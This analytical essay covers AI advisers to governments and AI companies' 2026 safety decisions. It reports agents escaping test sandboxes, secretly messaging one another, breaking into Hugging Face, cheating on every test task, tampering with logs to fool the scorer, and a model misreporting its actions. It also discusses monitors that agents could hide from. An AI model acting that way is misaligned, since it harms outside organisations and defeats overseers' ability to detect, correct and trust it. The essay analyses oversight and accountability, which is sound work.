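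Refusing to build advisers until they are excellent wouldn't prevent lock-in, because somebody else's tool would gain the early advantage. Forethought therefore encourages people who worry about it to compete. It also warns that automation could weaken the advantage responsible organisations have now. Building a good tool for tracking misinformation takes editorial judgement and expertise today, but may soon take mainly computing power, which anyone with money can buy.

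AI policy also raises a conflict of interest, because a government that asks an AI model whether to regulate AI companies is consulting one of those companies' products. Goldhaber notes that developers have a strong incentive to make their systems subtly play down catastrophic risk. A company could also gain if its model exaggerated the danger of competitors' systems, or favoured rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Goldhaber gives no example of a company doing any of this. But a model could become biased without anyone ordering it, if the staff who rate its answers share their employer's view of what sounds reasonable.

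### Making advisers deserve trust

Forethought's main remedy for lock-in is to make tools open to audit, so that outsiders can inspect how they work and measure how they behave. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to demonstrate competence, let people test and refute their claims, and record where their information came from. That record would help an official's staff check a recommendation. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The methods that work best make users verify the advice. This takes time, so leaders are most likely to skip it in a crisis.

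Using several advisers helps only to the extent that their mistakes are independent. If three advisers each miss 20% of dangers, independently of one another, all three miss only 0.8% of dangers. If half of each adviser's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss about 10%, and adding a fourth or fifth adviser with the same blind spot would hardly reduce that.

Models differ on some subjects. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs and found significant differences on escalation in 27 of 28 pairs. They found none on whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was no. That answer may well be right, but the models could also share it because they learned from similar text. Agreement between AI advisers is therefore only weak evidence that their advice is sound, though disagreement is a useful warning. A leader with several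 advisers can also choose the one that supports the leader's existing view.

Goldhaber wants AI advisers to share methods so that rival governments can accept the same conclusions, but this would make the advisers less independent and more likely to make the same mistakes. If they wrongly judged a dangerous project to be safe, every government would receive the same bad advice and trust it more because the advisers agreed. Sharing the evidence and the rules for checking it, while keeping the models separate, might preserve some of the benefits of both shared methods and independence.

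Published track records are weak evidence of how well an adviser judges rare disasters, but they should still help against lock-in, because officials who trust an old tool could see that a new one has a better record. The West Point experiment suggests that trained users pay attention to such evidence, so it is important that someone other than the seller produces it.

Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should concentrate on evaluation, which could cost less than building tools and would put pressure on developers. Jensen and colleagues' method of changing the country in an otherwise identical scenario could be adapted to test for conflicts of interest. In their nuclear scenarios, the models chose a threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries'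 real policies, so it doesn't prove bias. An evaluator could ask a model whether a safety incident justifies halting a release, and change only the name of the company involved. It would be harder to excuse a model that was consistently more lenient towards its own maker.

Evaluators would also have to test the decisions people make with an adviser, because judging the adviser's words alone can mislead them, as with the flattering but useful chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. They could have officials record their own judgement before seeing the advice, as participants in the aircraft experiments did, and then count how often the advice corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. They would need to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model, since an update can change a familiar adviser's behaviour within days, as the GPT-4o update did.

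## Decisions at AI companies in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI staff saw signs that the company's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, were getting out of the closed environments where OpenAI trains and tests them. The work continued, and in July the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, OpenAI noticed a much smaller escape within minutes and paused training of its most capable models. Eight days after that escape, it said it had cancelled the release of a new model that had done badly in safety tests. OpenAI had better information in September than in May, but it also had a lawsuit, a Senate hearing and public embarrassment to consider.

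### Eight weeks of warning signs

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's decisions comes from the technical report it published on 26 August. On 8 May an agent received a task that needed files it couldn't reach, and it tried to get onto the internet to fetch them. Over the next few days, other agents began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet.

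| Date | What staff learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders in charge of incident response still hadn't grasped this in early July |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents that were exchanging messages and exploring the network during a test of hacking skills | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
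| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing yet | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led to stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

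On 27 June the responders had worked out much of what the agents were doing, so they did not lack information. Stopping one test would also have lost little work. If it lost a day's work, and a serious breach would do as much harm as losing a year's work, stopping was worthwhile at any chance of a breach above 1 in 365, or about 0.3%. But a test of hacking skills produces suspicious activity by design, and the on-call staff may have thought the test was working as intended.

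In early July OpenAI's leaders learned that agents had taken over a piece of software, but not that agents had been cooperating for weeks. They fixed the software and reported the flaw to its developer. The day after testing resumed, agents found another way out. The fixes would have been a reasonable response to a software fault, but the main problem was how the agents behaved when a task was difficult.

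OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring can help with the signs it missed, but acting on the others required someone with the authority to stop a test and a rule about when to use that authority.

OpenAI also says the safeguards around its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. It had left them out of the test to measure the models' full abilities. If OpenAI is right, it could have been warned by running the same monitors without letting them block anything. But OpenAI assessed the safeguards after it knew what the attack looked like, so its claim is weaker evidence than a detection during the test would have been.

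### How OpenAI learned it was responsible

On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was behind the breach when it heard that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found traces of an OpenAI system. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced what had happened.

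Hugging Face would probably have identified OpenAI before long, so OpenAI's quick announcement doesn't show what it would have done if nobody else could have found out. The decision to stop the test is easier to interpret, because responders started shutting down the agents' access in the first hours of 20 July, apparently before they made the connection to Hugging Face. An internal alert was therefore enough to stop the test this time, probably because the agents had by then got much further into OpenAI's own systems. On 25 July, after the news was public, OpenAI took the larger step of ending all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

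### The outside investigation

OpenAI invited investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

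Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheating, and even tried to tamper with logs. A company that thought its agents were only looking for answers might respond by hiding the answers better, which wouldn't stop the agents from trying to deceive the scorer.

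But OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the signs in May, the decision of 27 June and the company's response. The independent evidence therefore covers the agents' behaviour, while the account of what people at OpenAI knew and decided comes from OpenAI itself. The company had reasons to be candid, since Hugging Face and others could check parts of the story, but no outsider has published a check of the internal decisions.

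METR has since asked for broader investigations. It has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

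### Pauses in the summer

In August, before the two reports appeared, OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models. By then it had done much of its own investigation and presented its findings at a security conference. Customers, officials and journalists had also heard the findings, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision to pause was due to the evidence and how much to the publicity.

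Anthropic had similar trouble with its Claude models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed and got into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic paused some of its training and evaluations, and METR began investigating there too. The simplest model of an AI race wouldn't predict that two close rivals would pause, but the pauses were partial, and neither company gave up developing new AI models.

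### September's escape and the restart

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline during training got limited internet access and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It disclosed the incident publicly on 25 September.

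Monitoring had clearly improved since July, when agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to them. The response was also much stronger than on 27 June, although querying a chatbot did far less harm than the activity the on-call staff tolerated that day. Two and a half hours is still a long time for such systems, since the agents in July learned how to cheat on a whole test in only four hours.

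No victim had complained this time, so OpenAI acted on what its own monitor found. But a second attack on an outside company would have hurt OpenAI far more than the first, so even a minor escape would have looked serious. Like DuPont in 1988, OpenAI may have changed its view of the danger, or only of how much the danger could hurt the company.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and announced this on 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The statement does not rule out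 that an agent could reach the internet with more effort, or reach it and be noticed too late.

METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

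A company that finds and repairs 10 flaws still doesn't know how many are left. A second team that searches independently can help estimate this number. Suppose the company's team finds 10 flaws and outsiders find 8, including 4 that the company also found. The outsiders have found 40% of the flaws the company knows about. If they found the same share of all flaws, there are about 20 in total. The two teams have found 14 between them, so about 6 remain. If both teams mostly find the easy flaws, the true number is higher. OpenAI restarted training largely on the evidence of its own search, and the public heard about that evidence three weeks later.

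### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of whether it follows human instructions. It sometimes misreported what it had done, continued a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Astra was a different model from the one that had escaped eight days before the announcement.

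Of OpenAI's decisions in 2026, this one gives the best evidence that a test result can stop a release. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at long tasks, and less likely to give up when work got hard. It had harmed nobody outside the company. The July attack probably made the test result more alarming, because OpenAI had also trained the model behind most of that attack to be very persistent, and staff had seen what such a model could do when it ignored its limits.

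OpenAI also faced strong outside pressure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* notes that a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week and that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. The Australian government and the United Nations had also found that OpenAI's agents had interfered with their websites. OpenAI would have had trouble defending the release of a model it knew to be less honest and less obedient.

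But the pressure can't explain everything, because it didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, weeks after the July attack. OpenAI rated that model's hacking abilities as critical, its highest level of concern. The main difference seems to be that the newer model did worse on tests of obedience and honesty. Pressure may have determined how strict OpenAI's standard was, and the tests showed which model failed to meet it. Two models are too few to be sure, and they also differed in other ways.

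Cancelling the release was also easier for OpenAI because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and hopes to build future models on the same base as the cancelled one. A company whose only product had failed the same tests would have had much more to lose, and might have changed the tests or released the model with a warning.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for this decision and its earlier pauses, but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. The argument is stronger because outsiders learned about the test results from OpenAI, which also ran the tests, set the standard for passing them and chose what to disclose. If another developer had seen similar results and released its model anyway, the public might not have known there was a decision to make.

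### Late information and unwelcome information

OpenAI was slower to inform some of the people its agents had affected. One experimental model accessed a database in Australia's health system, and Australia learned only after a delay that the intrusion involved a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. An organisation that hears late can't change its passwords, check for missing data or warn its users in time. OpenAI needed time to search its records, but it also had more reason than the victims to wait until it was certain.

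Some outside assessments took place before the July attack. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report. But the behaviour that led to the attack appeared at OpenAI in May. Even an accurate review every few months can miss behaviour that agents develop within a week, much as SAGE underestimated the spread of Covid because its figures were out of date.

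METR (2026) also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from models that automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the report afterward. The correction is useful, but it concerns how Anthropic described the risk, and the review doesn't show that Anthropic changed any decision about a model.

In the same month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was similar to DuPont's 1975 promise. Without it, managers have to decide each time whether to pause, with competitors and a launch date in mind. Anthropic did pause some work after its own incidents, so it still responds to evidence, but outsiders now have less to hold it to when the next warning is ambiguous.

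In September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei publicly called for slower development. President Donald Trump heard these warnings, but he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would leave them to it, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He was unwilling to impede an industry driving the economy and the stock market.

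Trump may not have believed the warnings, or he may have believed them and cared more about growth. The executives were also poorly placed to deliver the warnings, because a president could reasonably ask why companies that wanted to slow down didn't do so, or suspect that their leaders wanted rules to hold back rivals. Evidence from people with no stake in the industry would address that suspicion, but it would make no difference to a president who had decided that growth was worth the risk.

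### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei had proposed in September that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which developers agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By the end of November they had announced these arrangements:

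| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-like access, which began by 15 October; can publish without approval |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Review under way in October; needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Model behaviour and resistance to attack | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
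| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind | Chooses its own priorities within the agreed access |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; will report to the company and the public |
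| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can see the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. This could ease the problem that rivals can learn what is possible from evidence of danger.

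Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident. This is clearly right, since OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. External evaluators working inside the company could have seen the agents' messages in May, but some of OpenAI's own staff did see them, and that wasn't enough. The evaluators would have had an advantage over staff only if they could take a warning past the on-call staff to senior managers or the public.

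### What the evaluators may publish

The companies had wanted more control than they got. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant power over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. METR can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

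These rights matter because selective publication can make a record look much better than it is. Suppose 30 of 100 reviews find a serious problem, and companies block 20 of those 30. The public then sees 80 reports, and only 10 of them (12.5%) describe a serious problem, although the true share is 30%. If evaluators announce every review when they start it, readers can at least count the 20 that never appeared. SecureBio's review is more exposed to this problem than METR's because Anthropic has to approve SecureBio's.

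OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their limited access falls short of what Altman had promised. He quotes a condition in Apollo's agreement that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This condition bears directly on decisions like the one on 27 June.

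Logs can show what an agent did, but often only employees can say who knew about it, what they thought it meant and why they didn't stop it. OpenAI's rule is understandable, since a single employee may be mistaken. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo Research may say publicly when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Readers would then know that something is missing, but not what it is. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the deal.

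Employees also have to be willing to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe otherwise will be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Secrecy similarly kept Rotblat from explaining to colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos.

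The companies also choose their evaluators, and some of the evaluators have other ties to them. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Readers have a reason to discount good news from evaluators with such ties, even though the ties don't make the findings false.

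Legal pressure probably didn't lead OpenAI to create its programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November over 80 alleged incidents, and that OpenAI announced the evaluators in the same week. But OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated 13 November. OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord. The rival's example, the accord and the summer's incidents are all plausible causes.

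It is too early to judge the results, because Transluce's six-week period can't end before late December and Apollo's four-month period can't end before mid-March. The terms announced so far deal mostly with access and publication, and less with what a company must do about a bad finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. A company could fix this by naming an executive who must respond in writing to each serious finding before a training run continues.

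### A channel between governments

Evaluators tell the company and the public what they find, but a foreign government may not trust them. In September the United States and China agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could give both governments the same warning about a type of system without revealing the methods behind it. It might also stop one of them from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack.

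Governments can use the channel to share only what they know. The US government learned about the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI had worked out its own part in it, partly by exchanging information with the victim. Australia, a US ally, learned late about an intrusion into its own health system. The Chinese government would probably have to wait even longer, unless companies had to report such incidents to their government by a fixed deadline and that government had agreed beforehand which ones to pass on.
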